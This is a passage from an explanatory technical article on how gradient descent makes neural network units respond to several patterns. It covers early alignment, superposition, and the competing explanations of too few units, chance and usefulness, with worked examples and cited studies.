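2. A small rise in h raises each score s_c by v_c times as much. Adding up the effects on L gives v̄ − v_y, where v̄ = p_0 v_0 + … + p_9 v_9 is the average of the unit's output weights under the current prediction.
3. If the unit fires, h rises one for one with z. Otherwise it doesn't move.
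4. A small rise in the weight of pixel i raises z by x_i times as much.

Multiplying these together gives a gradient of (v̄ − v_y) x. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, with a step size η, so for every image on which the unit fires

w ← w + η (v_y − v̄) x

b ← b + η (v_y − v̄)

An image that doesn't activate the unit doesn't change it. The coefficient v_y − v̄ is positive when the unit supports the true class more than it supports the network's current prediction.

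Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, the trained weights are the initial weights plus a weighted sum of training images. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this for any linear layer trained by gradient descent and trace the idea to work on the perceptron from 1964. They also note that if an input is orthogonal to every training input, the learned part of the weights contributes nothing to the layer's response. For example, if a pixel is zero in every training image, its weight stays at its random initial value.

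### A unit with high output weights for 3 and 8

Suppose that a unit has output weights of +0.5 for 3, +0.4 for 8 and −0.1 for each of the other eight digits. At the start of training the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so

v̄ = 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4 − 8 × 0.1) = 0.01

Gradient descent adds each 3 that activates the unit to the unit's weights with a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.01 = +0.49, each 8 with +0.39, and each other digit with −0.11. The 3s and 8s both get positive coefficients as long as their output weights start above the average, even if the two digits don't look alike. About five of ten random output weights usually start above the average, so hidden units normally start with some mixing of classes.

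If the classes are equally common and the unit fires for every image, the coefficients cancel: 0.49 + 0.39 − 8 × 0.11 = 0. Ink that all ten digits have in common then drops out. Writing m₃ and m₈ for the average 3 and the average 8, and m for the average of all digits, the total change is proportional to

0.6 (m₃ − m) + 0.5 (m₈ − m)

The 0.6 and 0.5 are how far the output weights for 3 and 8 are above the other classes' weight of −0.1. So the ratio of the pattern coefficients is 1.26 if we count whole images, and 1.2 if we count each digit's difference from the average digit.

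In practice, a unit fires for only some of the images. A class's contribution to the average update is its share of the training set, times the share of its images that activate the unit, times its coefficient. The last two rows of the table use a unit that happens to start out firing for more of the 8s.

| Situation | Contribution of 3s | Contribution of 8s | Ratio of 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes are 10% of the data, and the unit fires for all images | 0.049 | 0.039 | 1.26 |
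| The unit fires for 40% of 3s and 80% of 8s | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.63 |
| The same, with 8s only 5% of the data | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.26 |

In the second row, 8 is the stronger pattern even though 3 has the higher output weight. So output weights alone aren't enough to tell which pattern is stronger in a unit.

The shares also change during training. Adding an image x with coefficient c raises the unit's pre-activation on any other image x′ by ηc(x·x′ + 1), where the 1 comes from the bias. Pixel values are never negative, so adding 3s raises the unit's response to other 3s and, because the digits overlap, also raises its response to 8s somewhat. In the earlier six-pixel example, adding pattern A once raises the response to A by 4ηc and to B by 2ηc.

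### What changes as training goes on

Gradient descent also changes the unit's output weights. For each image, it raises v_y by η(1 − p_y)h and lowers every other v_c by ηp_c h. If one 3 and one 8 activate the unit equally and the predictions are uniform, the two images together raise its output weights for 3 and 8 by 0.8ηh each and lower the other eight by 0.2ηh each. A higher output weight for 3 then adds more of the 3 to the incoming weights, so the unit responds more strongly to 3s and its output weight for 3 grows faster.

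A unit's incoming and output weights grow together, so one can't become large while the other stays small. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses a known conservation law for networks with a single output, under which the square of a unit's output weight minus the squared length of its incoming weight vector stays constant when training steps are very small.

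As predictions improve, most images barely change the unit's weights. The coefficient equals the sum, over the wrong classes, of the probability p_c times the gap v_y − v_c. If the network is nearly certain of the right answer, every term is close to zero. The table below holds the output weights at 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 and varies only the prediction.

| Image | Prediction | v̄ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
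| Any 3 at the start | 10% for every class | 0.01 | +0.49 |
| An easy 3 | 99% 3, 1% 5 | 0.494 | +0.006 |
| A 3 that resembles a 5 | 40% 3, 60% 5 | 0.14 | +0.36 |
| A 5 that resembles a 3 | 40% 5, 60% 3 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| A 3 that resembles an 8 | 40% 3, 60% 8 | 0.44 | +0.06 |
| An 8 that resembles a 3 | 40% 8, 60% 3 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

One 3 that the network mistakes for a 5 now changes the unit's weights as much as sixty easy 3s. Confusions between 3 and 8 have only a sixth of that effect, because the unit supports both classes almost equally. Late in training, this unit is therefore shaped far more by the need to separate its two classes from all the others than by the need to separate 3s from 8s, which other units have to do. Training still pushes the unit weakly toward specialization by adding 3s that look like 8s to its weights and subtracting 8s that look like 3s. This push is proportional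 to the gap between the unit's two output weights and would vanish if they were equal, which is one reason that a unit can keep responding to both classes after early training.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves where the weight vectors end up when images of the same class are positively correlated and images of different classes are negatively correlated. The result covers softmax with cross-entropy and any number of classes. Starting from small weights, the weight vectors for a class end up pointing in the direction that maximizes the smallest weighted sum over that class's images, relative to the vector's length. That direction depends on the hardest images, those with the smallest weighted sums, and no longer on the typical ones.

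### Why weight images are blotchy

In ordinary digit networks, a 3-and-8 unit's weight image rarely looks like a 3 laid over an 8. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each that classifies about 96 percent of new digits correctly. 3Blue1Brown had hoped to find small edges in the first layer, but the weights there look "almost random", with "strange blobby shapes". Irie et al. likewise remark that people can seldom interpret weight matrices, apart from special cases such as convolutional filters.

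The update rule explains the blotches. Early in training, adding thousands of people's 3s together makes a blur. Subtracting the other digits then removes the ink they share with the 3s and leaves patches where one class has more ink than the rest. Later, hard cases dominate the updates, in near-opposite pairs such as a 3 that looks like a 5 and a 5 that looks like a 3. Their lower halves are almost the same, but in the upper half the 3 has its stroke on the right and the 5 has it on the left. Adding the 3 at +0.36 and subtracting the 5 at −0.36 cancels the lower half and leaves a bright patch at the upper right and a dark one at the upper left, which together don't resemble a digit. The unit also contains 8s, which have ink on both sides, so they make the bright patch brighter and the dark patch less dark.

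The random initial weights also remain in the sum. They are easiest to see near the border, where digits have little or no ink, but large initial weights can be visible everywhere. Boursier and Flammarion describe the extreme case, called lazy training, in which a network that starts with large weights fits its data while its weights barely change.

A unit can respond to two well-defined patterns even if its weight image looks blotchy, so watching how it responds to inputs is a better test. 3Blue1Brown suggests drawing a 3 in an interactive version of the network, slowly extending it into an 8, and noting which units change when the prediction changes from 3 to 8. A unit that supports 3 and 8 equally should stay active throughout.

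Clean weight images appear under favorable conditions. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, trained 50 hidden units to tell 0s from 1s. They subtracted the average image from every digit, so that images of different classes were mostly negatively correlated, and drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of one millionth. After 15,000 steps, the average weight image of the units that supported each digit looked much like that digit's average image. With only two very different classes, few images are hard to classify, so few distort the weight images.

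### Units that start from very small weights

In the same experiment, which began with tiny weights, the units on each side had turned by about step 2,000 to point along the sum of their class's images. Researchers call this phase early alignment. The weights grew noticeably and the error fell only after about step 3,000. Alignment then weakened as the error fell, and the researchers suggest this may be because the units also had to deal with some images of the other digit.

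A unit's incoming weights can change direction before they grow much. If its incoming and output weights are both about one millionth, its effect on the scores is about a millionth of a millionth, so the network's predictions stay near their starting values and each unit trains independently of the others. The incoming weights change at a rate proportional to the output weight. Because the output weight is about as small as they are, they change quickly relative to their own size and can turn through a large angle long before the unit noticeably affects any prediction.

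During this phase, gradient descent uses only the images that make a unit fire, moving its weight vector toward those of the class it supports and away from those of the other class. Min, Mallada and Vidal prove that, for two classes correlated as in their experiment, every unit ends up either firing for all images of its own class and none of the other, or firing for no images and never changing again. A unit that fires for at least one image of its own class at the start always reaches the first outcome.

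Boursier and Flammarion prove a more general version that holds for almost any data set. The units turn toward a small number of "extremal" directions. In these directions, the combined pull of the active images lies along the weight vector, so it no longer turns the vector. Most of the data sets that theorists have analyzed in full have only one or two such directions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that when the images are mutually orthogonal, each unit lines up almost at once with the sum of the images that activate it, with each image added or subtracted according to its label.

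An extremal direction is a sum over images, so if a class contains several patterns, the sum contains all of them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that this mixture can last through training. Their data consist of several clusters with orthogonal centers, each labeled only as one of two classes. After training, the weights of every hidden unit contain nearly equal amounts of all the cluster centers in its class, and the biases are close to zero, so each unit responds to images from any of those clusters. The amounts are nearly equal because an image's coefficient in the weight update depends on its label and the current prediction, and at the start of training both are the same for every cluster in a class.

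When Li, Pan and colleagues gave each cluster its own label, the units in their network learned one cluster each. This result depends partly on the design, in which each unit feeds only one class. But the same design also allows mixed units, since they constructed a network of this form that has them and classifies almost perfectly. They ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, by training 30 new hidden units on top of an existing network. When they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, the units' weights matched all five classes in their group about equally. With the ten original labels, the units' weights mostly matched one class each.

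Units that blend patterns early in training can also separate later. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what may be the smallest case, a network with two ReLU units that learns to imitate another network with two ReLU units, so it has enough units to learn each pattern separately. The target units' weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, and the inputs are random. From a small start, both learning units first turn toward the direction halfway between the two targets, so each blends both patterns. Once they have grown, their combined output is too high on some inputs and too low on others, and the remaining error drives them apart until, from typical starting points, each matches a different target. The halfway state is unstable because it is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but a small step in the right direction still lowers the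 error.

If classes are negatively correlated, as in the setting of Min, Zhu and Vidal, training leaves no unit that responds to more than one of them. The average activations for any two classes end up orthogonal, and because activations are never negative, this can happen only if no unit is active in both. Images of 3s and 8s are unlikely to be negatively correlated because they have so much ink in common.

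Gradient descent doesn't reliably give each unit a single pattern, even when the data forms well-separated clusters and the network has far more units than clusters. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on data from 25 clusters, with a different input direction determining the right answer in each cluster. About 16 percent of the active ReLU units had weights closely aligned with a single cluster, and about two thirds of those, or roughly a tenth of all active units, also got most of their activation from it. Some of the remaining units may respond to nothing recognizable rather than to any of several patterns, and the networks were trained to predict a number rather than a class.

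A unit's random initial weights affect how much it eventually contributes to the network's output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network that learns a simple linear function from random inputs, one example at a time. Four or more units can represent this function exactly in infinitely many ways, but when the initial weights are small, every unit turns toward one of two opposite directions. Let A be the size of a unit's output weight and B the component of its incoming weights in its eventual direction. Early in training, each step adds a small multiple of B to A and the same multiple of A to B, so their sum grows exponentially while their difference shrinks toward zero. The unit's eventual contribution is roughly proportional to the square of its initial A + B. If two units with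 the same direction start with sums in the ratio 3 to 2, their contributions end up in a ratio of about 9 to 4.

The units need not all grow at once. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), in the limit of very small starting weights, one unit becomes active first, the error settles at a lower level, and the remaining error then guides how the dormant units change. The pattern a unit learns can therefore depend on how much of the error earlier units have already removed, and for which patterns.

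### Adam, weight decay and convolution

Many networks use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. As a result, the trained weights are no longer a plain sum of images. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient, so every pixel's weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, whether the pixel lies in the middle of most digits or has ink in only a handful. Small differences between classes therefore affect the weights more, and the ratio of 0.49 to 0.39 no longer carries over to the weights.

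Adam may also produce fewer shared units. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares it with gradient descent on points in a plane. One class has a single cluster on the left, and the other has two clusters on the right, centered in one experiment at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Under gradient descent, all units for the second class turned to (1, 0), the average direction of its two clusters, so each fires for both. Under Adam, some of these units pointed along (1, 1) and others along (1, −1). A unit with weights (1, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.525 at the upper center and −0.075 at the lower one, so it responds mainly to the upper cluster. The units split because Adam's steps are the same size in both coordinates. If a unit starts slightly above the horizontal, the vertical part of its gradient is small but points upward, and a step based on signs moves the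 unit as far up as to the right. The proofs fix the output weights and use a simplified error measure, so they don't establish how much sharing Adam prevents in a full image classifier.

Weight decay shrinks old contributions. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.9999, so an image's contribution falls to 37 percent of its original size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1 percent after 50,000. The random starting values shrink in the same way, including those on pixels that are always blank. Recent hard examples therefore make up more of the weight image than older ones.

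Weight decay can also group units that would otherwise stay scattered. In a small experiment in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a network with large starting weights and no decay fitted its four training points quickly, but its units never aligned in a few directions. With decay, it fitted the points within a few hundred steps, and much later the units that were still firing gathered into two main groups. A network with small starting weights and no decay reached a similar arrangement but took longer to fit the data. Two main directions can therefore form through early alignment or through slow regrouping under decay, long after the network has fitted the data.

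In a convolutional layer, the gradient for a filter sums the patches where the filter fires, each weighted by its error signal, so the filter becomes a weighted sum of patches. Patches from a 3 and an 8 may contain nearly the same curved stroke, and the filter then learns one pattern that serves both classes. If they contain different strokes, the filter comes to respond to either one, in the same way as a unit that sees the whole digit.

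The sum also holds in deeper layers, with the activations of the layer below in place of pixels. Those activations change as the lower layers learn, so a deep unit's weights mix contributions from older and newer versions of the lower layers' features. Boursier and Flammarion cite experiments that found early alignment in more complex networks trained on real data, but extending the proofs beyond two layers seems to be "widely open", according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

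## Why units stay shared: too few units, chance, or usefulness

Early training mixes patterns in most hidden units, and later training often doesn't separate them. Researchers have offered three explanations. A layer may have fewer units than there are useful features, so some units have to respond to several. The random starting weights may put two features on one unit, with nothing in training to push them apart. Or the patterns may require the same output, so the network's task is to combine them. One network can contain units shared for each of these reasons, but the explanations imply different effects from changing the layer's width, the random seed, the initial biases or the data.

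### Six features on four units

The shortage explanation assumes that the task has more useful features than the layer has units. It also assumes that most features are absent from most images, so two unrelated ones seldom appear together, and that later layers can identify which feature was present by combining the activations of several units. If all three assumptions hold, sharing causes few errors and lets the network keep features it would otherwise lose.

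For example, four units can carry six features, A to F, if each feature activates a different pair of units. A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 1 and 3, C 1 and 4, D 2 and 3, E 2 and 4, and F 3 and 4. Unit 1 is an OR of A, B and C, and each other unit is also an OR of three features. A unit in the next layer can detect A by computing ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of units 1 and 2. The detectors for the other features have the same form.

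| Features present | Activations of units 1 to 4 | Detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A |
| A and B | 2, 1, 1, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| A and F | 1, 1, 1, 1 | all six |

The detectors make no mistakes when one feature appears at a time, but any two features together cause false detections. If each feature independently appears in 1 percent of images, two or more appear together in only 0.15 percent of images, but this rises to 58 percent if each appears in 30 percent, which makes the code useless.

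Storing features this way, with more features than the layer has units, is called superposition. A feature's direction is the list of activations it produces, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) for A, and in superposition these directions overlap. A layer of n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### A car feature spread over dog units

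The best-known case in an image classifier comes from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a car detector in layer 4c that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature feeds into several units that mainly detect dogs, and there is no equally clean car detector. The researchers conclude that such mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a clean car unit and then combined its signal with other features. They suggest that this frees units for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

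The circuit shows that the network can separate cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't explain why the next layer mixes them. It is weaker evidence that the network mixed them because it had too few units. Both layers trained at the same time from random weights, so training didn't start with a finished car detector and then mix it with something else. The connections from the car unit to the dog units also started with random weights, and some of these could have survived by chance.

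### When sharing lowers the error

Small networks with known features allow a more direct test. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generated synthetic features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise between 0 and 1. Their network compressed the features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructed x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They weighted the error on each feature by an importance they chose.

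With 20 features and five hidden numbers, a network trained on common features kept the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A network without the final ReLU never did this because it could not filter out interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the readout of another.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number, h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works it out for features that are each 1 (present) with probability p and 0 (absent) otherwise. If h is the first feature minus the second, the network can recover the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both values are correct unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both values are wrong. The expected error is therefore 2p². If the network instead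 stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the expected error is p. Sharing h therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half.

This hidden number is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so it isn't disjunctive. A ReLU would remove the second feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five units. When features were common, each unit represented one. As features became rarer, some units represented several, sometimes alongside single-feature units in the same network. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and displayed the one with the lowest error, so the result shows which arrangement is best rather than how often training produces it.

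They point out that this second experiment has a weakness, because a network doesn't need a ReLU to reproduce its input. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two ReLU units per feature if each feature is computed separately. These networks again shared units between features.

Which features share a unit also depends on how often they appear together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features mutually exclusive, those features tended to interfere with each other in the networks. Features that always appeared together got separate directions if there was room. If there wasn't, the network merged them and stored roughly their average. Cars and dogs seem closer to mutually exclusive features, and fur and ears to features that always appear together.

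The effect of co-occurrence can reverse when the training objective limits how many units are active. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express another network's activations using only a few active units. It proves that frequent co-occurrence causes mixing in these networks, whether or not the features are correlated. The reversal may occur because using one unit for two features that often appear together leaves fewer units active. Ordinary classifiers have no such limit, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

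### How a layer divides its capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how much of a layer each feature should get. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, they define its capacity as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for a feature that the layer ignores. In the four-unit code, A's direction has a product of 2 with itself, 1 with each of B, C, D and E, and 0 with F, so its capacity is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. All capacities together can't exceed the number of units. Here they add up to 3, and the limit is 4.

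If a little more capacity would reduce the error more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A lowers the total error. The best allocation therefore follows a rule from economics, that all features with partial capacity must gain equally from a little more. A feature that would still gain more than this at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one that would gain less even from its first bit of capacity gets no capacity.

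Sharing occurs only if returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension is worth more than the second. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that must output a weighted sum of squared features. In that network, returns diminish only if the features' kurtosis k, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, is above 3. If a feature is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two opposite values equally often, k is 1/p, where p is how often it is nonzero, so k is above 3 only if the feature is nonzero less than a third of the time.

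Above the threshold, a feature with importance v shares its dimensions if

2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

where the cut-off λ depends on the number of dimensions and on the importance of the other features. For features that are nonzero one time in eleven, k is 11, so those with an importance between 0.2λ and λ share. Rarer features have a higher k and a wider range.

The main difficulty with the shortage explanation is its first premise, that the network has more useful features than units. In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can count them, but the features of a trained classifier are usually unknown. A digit network with 300 hidden units has far more units than classes, but it could still be short of units if thousands of stroke shapes were useful.

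A shortage of units also doesn't guarantee sharing, because training may drop features instead. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about this. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It had a lower error than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had mixed the features slightly in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task with squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With loss functions that penalize large errors more heavily, the network spread the error more evenly across the features.

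### Features that start on the same unit

According to the chance explanation, units can stay shared even when there are enough of them. It assumes that random starting weights connect several features most strongly to the same unit, that training strengthens whichever connection is already strongest, and that the resulting overlap does too little harm for training to remove it. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call the result incidental polysemanticity.

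An earlier report from the group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes an experiment with n features and at least as many units. The network reconstructs its input, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but each training example contains only one feature. Training also adds an L1 penalty, which is a cost proportional to the total size of the activations. A weight from a feature to a unit grows at a rate proportional to its own size, while the penalty λ shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Weights above the threshold

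θ = λ / (1 − ‖W‖²)

grow and those below it shrink, where ‖W‖ is the length of the feature's weight vector. As this length approaches 1, the threshold rises. With λ = 0.001, for instance, θ is 0.01 when ‖W‖² is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. Eventually only one weight survives, usually the one that started largest, so each feature ends up on a single unit.

Two features collide if their largest starting weights lead to the same one of the m units, which has probability 1/m. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of collisions is

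n(n − 1) / 2m ≈ n² / 2m

In half of these cases, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then also activates the other's output, and the resulting error drives at least one of the two weights toward zero. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU removes the interference and the features keep sharing the unit. That leaves about n²/4m shared units.

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared units in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed with the formula fairly well. The layer would need more than 16,384 units, 64 times the number of features, to bring the expected number of shared units below one.

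In the surviving pairs, however, each shared unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so it isn't an OR. Training breaks up the same-sign collisions, which would have made disjunctive units. The report suggests that same-sign sharing could also be harmless if context, perhaps from other active units, shows which feature is present, but its main experiment doesn't test this.

The result may also depend on the training data. A reader commented that features that never appear together can overlap without interfering with each other, and predicted that much of the sharing would disappear if features appeared independently. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but the effect of co-occurrence still needed to be measured.

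### Noise and the number of overlapping solutions

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* finds that noise in the activations, like the L1 penalty, can keep features together. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain why noise should favor spreading each feature over several units. Their example is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a fraction D of the units. If each feature has a single unit, dropout often erases the feature. Over N layers, a code without redundancy keeps about (1 − D)^N of its capacity, while a redundant code can keep about 1 − D. With 20 percent dropout and five layers, a code keeps about 33 percent of its capacity without redundancy and can keep about 80 percent with it.

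Spreading a feature across several units leaves fewer units for other features, even if it doesn't mix them together. If every feature needs four units, a layer of 400 can hold only 100 features before they start to overlap, so noise that leads to spreading can create a shortage of units in a layer that seems wide enough. Marshall and Kirchner trained autoencoders on photographs and found that more dropout generally made the code more redundant. They measured whole layers, though, and didn't count how many features each unit carried.

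Another reason for overlap may be that there are more ways to overlap than to stay separate. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units on a formula with eight clauses, each an AND of two inputs. One unit per clause would have been enough, but training spread each clause over several units and put several clauses on each unit. They suggest, but haven't proved, that overlapping solutions far outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to settle in an overlapping one and then can't leave it.

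By a rough count, far more arrangements are possible when a unit can serve several clauses. If the clauses stay separate, each of the 16 units serves one of the eight clauses or none, which gives at most 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. If a unit can serve any set of clauses, it has 2⁸ = 256 options, and the total is 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But many of these arrangements wouldn't compute the formula, and gradient descent doesn't pick among the rest at random. It may reach a few solutions from most starting points and almost never reach others.

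The experiment also can't separate chance from usefulness. The formula is an OR of its eight clauses, so the correct output is the same whichever clause is true, and the network never needs to tell them apart.

### Starting with negative biases

If shared units form only because of where training starts, a different starting point should give fewer of them without raising the error. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They randomly compressed 512 features into 64 inputs and trained a network, usually with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, to recover each feature. On average, eight features were present at a time. To classify the units, they presented the features one by one and counted a unit as single-feature if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its summed response.

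Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error with very different numbers of single-feature units. Those units had moderately negative biases, while the most heavily shared units had positive biases, so the researchers lowered all initial biases by 1. No unit could fire at first, so they added weight decay that slowly moved the biases toward zero until training could begin. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Most of the shared units disappeared at every learning rate, and the final error stayed about the same.

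One likely reason is that the threshold falls slowly, so a unit first fires for the feature it matches best and strengthens its response to that feature before it responds to others.

The effect of negative initial biases on error depended on the layer's width. With more than 512 units, enough for one per feature, the networks with these biases had a slightly lower error than the others. With 256 to 512 units their error was slightly higher, as expected under the shortage explanation, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference. Wider layers had more single-feature units, but the share of units that were single-feature was highest when the layer had one unit per feature. More training might have raised that share in the widest layers.

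Every network still had some shared units. With 64 inputs, exactly 65 units responded to a large share of the features, regardless of the learning rate. With 32 inputs there were 33 such units, and with 128 there were 130. Jermyn and colleagues found that these units together pass on an approximate copy of the input, which adjusts the outputs of the single-feature units. The number of shared units depends on the size of the input, not on the random initialization, so the task apparently requires them.

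Negative initial biases were less reliable when the networks had to compute absolute values, and worked only with a high learning rate or slower weight decay. In that task, networks with more single-feature units had lower errors, but training still often ended in solutions with shared units.

### Patterns that call for the same answer

In the experiments by Lecomte and colleagues and by Jermyn and colleagues, the network must output every feature separately or preserve it for later, so joining two features is at best harmless. A classifier, however, often has to join features. For example, people write a 7 with or without a crossbar, and both versions should raise the score for 7.

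A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that patterns A and B are equally common and never appear together. Let u_A be the list of changes that A should make to the class scores, and u_B the same for B. A unit that fires equally for both patterns makes the same changes v in each case, so its squared error over the two patterns is

|u_A − v|² + |u_B − v|²

This error is smallest when v is halfway between u_A and u_B, where it equals ½|u_A − u_B|². For the two kinds of 7, u_A and u_B are equal, so the error is zero. If the two patterns are instead a 3 and an 8, and each should raise only its own digit's score by 1, the unit raises both scores by 0.5. This leaves an error of 1, which other units have to correct.

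On this account, the task requires units that respond to any of several cases, such as the dog-head unit. The best evidence is that groupings changed with the labels when Li, Pan and colleagues merged classes and when Farzmahdi and colleagues relabeled mirrored house numbers. Neither the number of units nor the content of the images can explain these changes.

But usefulness explains only why joining two patterns does no harm, not why a single unit should join them. Two separate units with the same output weights would raise the same score without responding falsely to hybrids of the two patterns. To explain why training joins the patterns in one unit, we still need to appeal to how gradient descent adds images to weights, a shortage of units, or chance.

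The usefulness explanation can also be made to fit almost any shared unit, because almost any two classes should affect some score in the same way. Both cats and cars, for example, should lower the score for goldfish. To show that the cat-and-car unit 4e:55 formed for that reason, one would also have to show that the classifier gets worse when later units can't treat the unit's two patterns alike.

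### A mixed response does not reveal its cause

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of a layer with two units and two features. If each feature has its own unit, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so the units look mixed although nothing is in superposition. Scherlis and colleagues also mention rotation as a cause of mixed units, but leave it out of their analysis.

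A ReLU makes such rotations less likely, because it acts on each unit separately and so favors some directions over others. But mixed units can still form when the layer has enough units for all its features. Suppose one unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₂, where both features are zero or positive. The first unit is an OR, since it responds to either feature. The next layer can recover x₂ from the second unit and x₁ by subtracting the second from the first. The two features' directions overlap, even though the layer has two units for two features.

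Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by the responses of single units. The directions must overlap, and one decoder must be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. A layer can meet this definition even when it has no more features than units, as in the example with x₁ + x₂. To show that a layer holds more features than units, one has to count the features a decoder can recover and find that they outnumber the units. In a trained classifier, one must first estimate what the features are.

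### What each explanation predicts

Taken separately, the three explanations make different predictions.

| Change | Too few units | Chance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layer | Sharing ends once there are enough units for the useful features | Shared pairs fall only in proportion to 1/width | Patterns with the same answer can stay joined |
| New random seed | Similar groups, made of features that rarely appear together | Different groups | Groups with the same answer recur |
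| Negative initial biases | Less sharing only at the cost of more errors | Less sharing at no cost | The join may move to a later layer or the class scores |
| Features appear together more often | Less sharing | Less sharing, because overlaps start to cause errors | Little change |
| Same images, new labels | Changes only if other features become useful | No particular change | Groups follow the labels |

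The toy experiments support both shortage and chance, under different conditions. The results of Jermyn and colleagues fit chance when units outnumber features, since a better initialization removes much of the sharing without increasing the loss. They fit shortage better when there are slightly too few units. But making features more frequent didn't reduce sharing in their networks. Single-feature units became rare once a typical input contained more features than the 64 input dimensions could separate. The simple prediction that sharing falls as features co-occur more often leaves out this limit on the input.

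The most direct evidence on random seeds comes from language models. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) compared interference between unrelated features in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. It found patterns common to both, and interventions based on these patterns also worked on other models. It concludes that superposition in language models "is NOT random". This is hard to explain if features share units only because of the models' starting weights. It fits a shortage of units better, because features that rarely appear together in one model's training text should also rarely appear together in another's if the texts are similar.

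Experimenters have tested the prediction about labels in image classifiers, and the result favors usefulness. The experiments on width, initial bias and co-occurrence described here all used synthetic features. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns single features rather than groups. A direct test would be to train InceptionV1 from several seeds and check whether cats and cars share a unit again. If they did so more often than other unrelated pairs, chance alone could not explain it.

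*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a way to separate features that chance has put together in one unit. The procedure is to duplicate the unit, halve the output weights of both copies so that the network's answers stay the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train a little longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This could also serve as a test for a single trained unit, since training puts much less pressure on the copies to separate if both patterns call for the same answer.

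## Which classes share a unit, and how the activation function decides it

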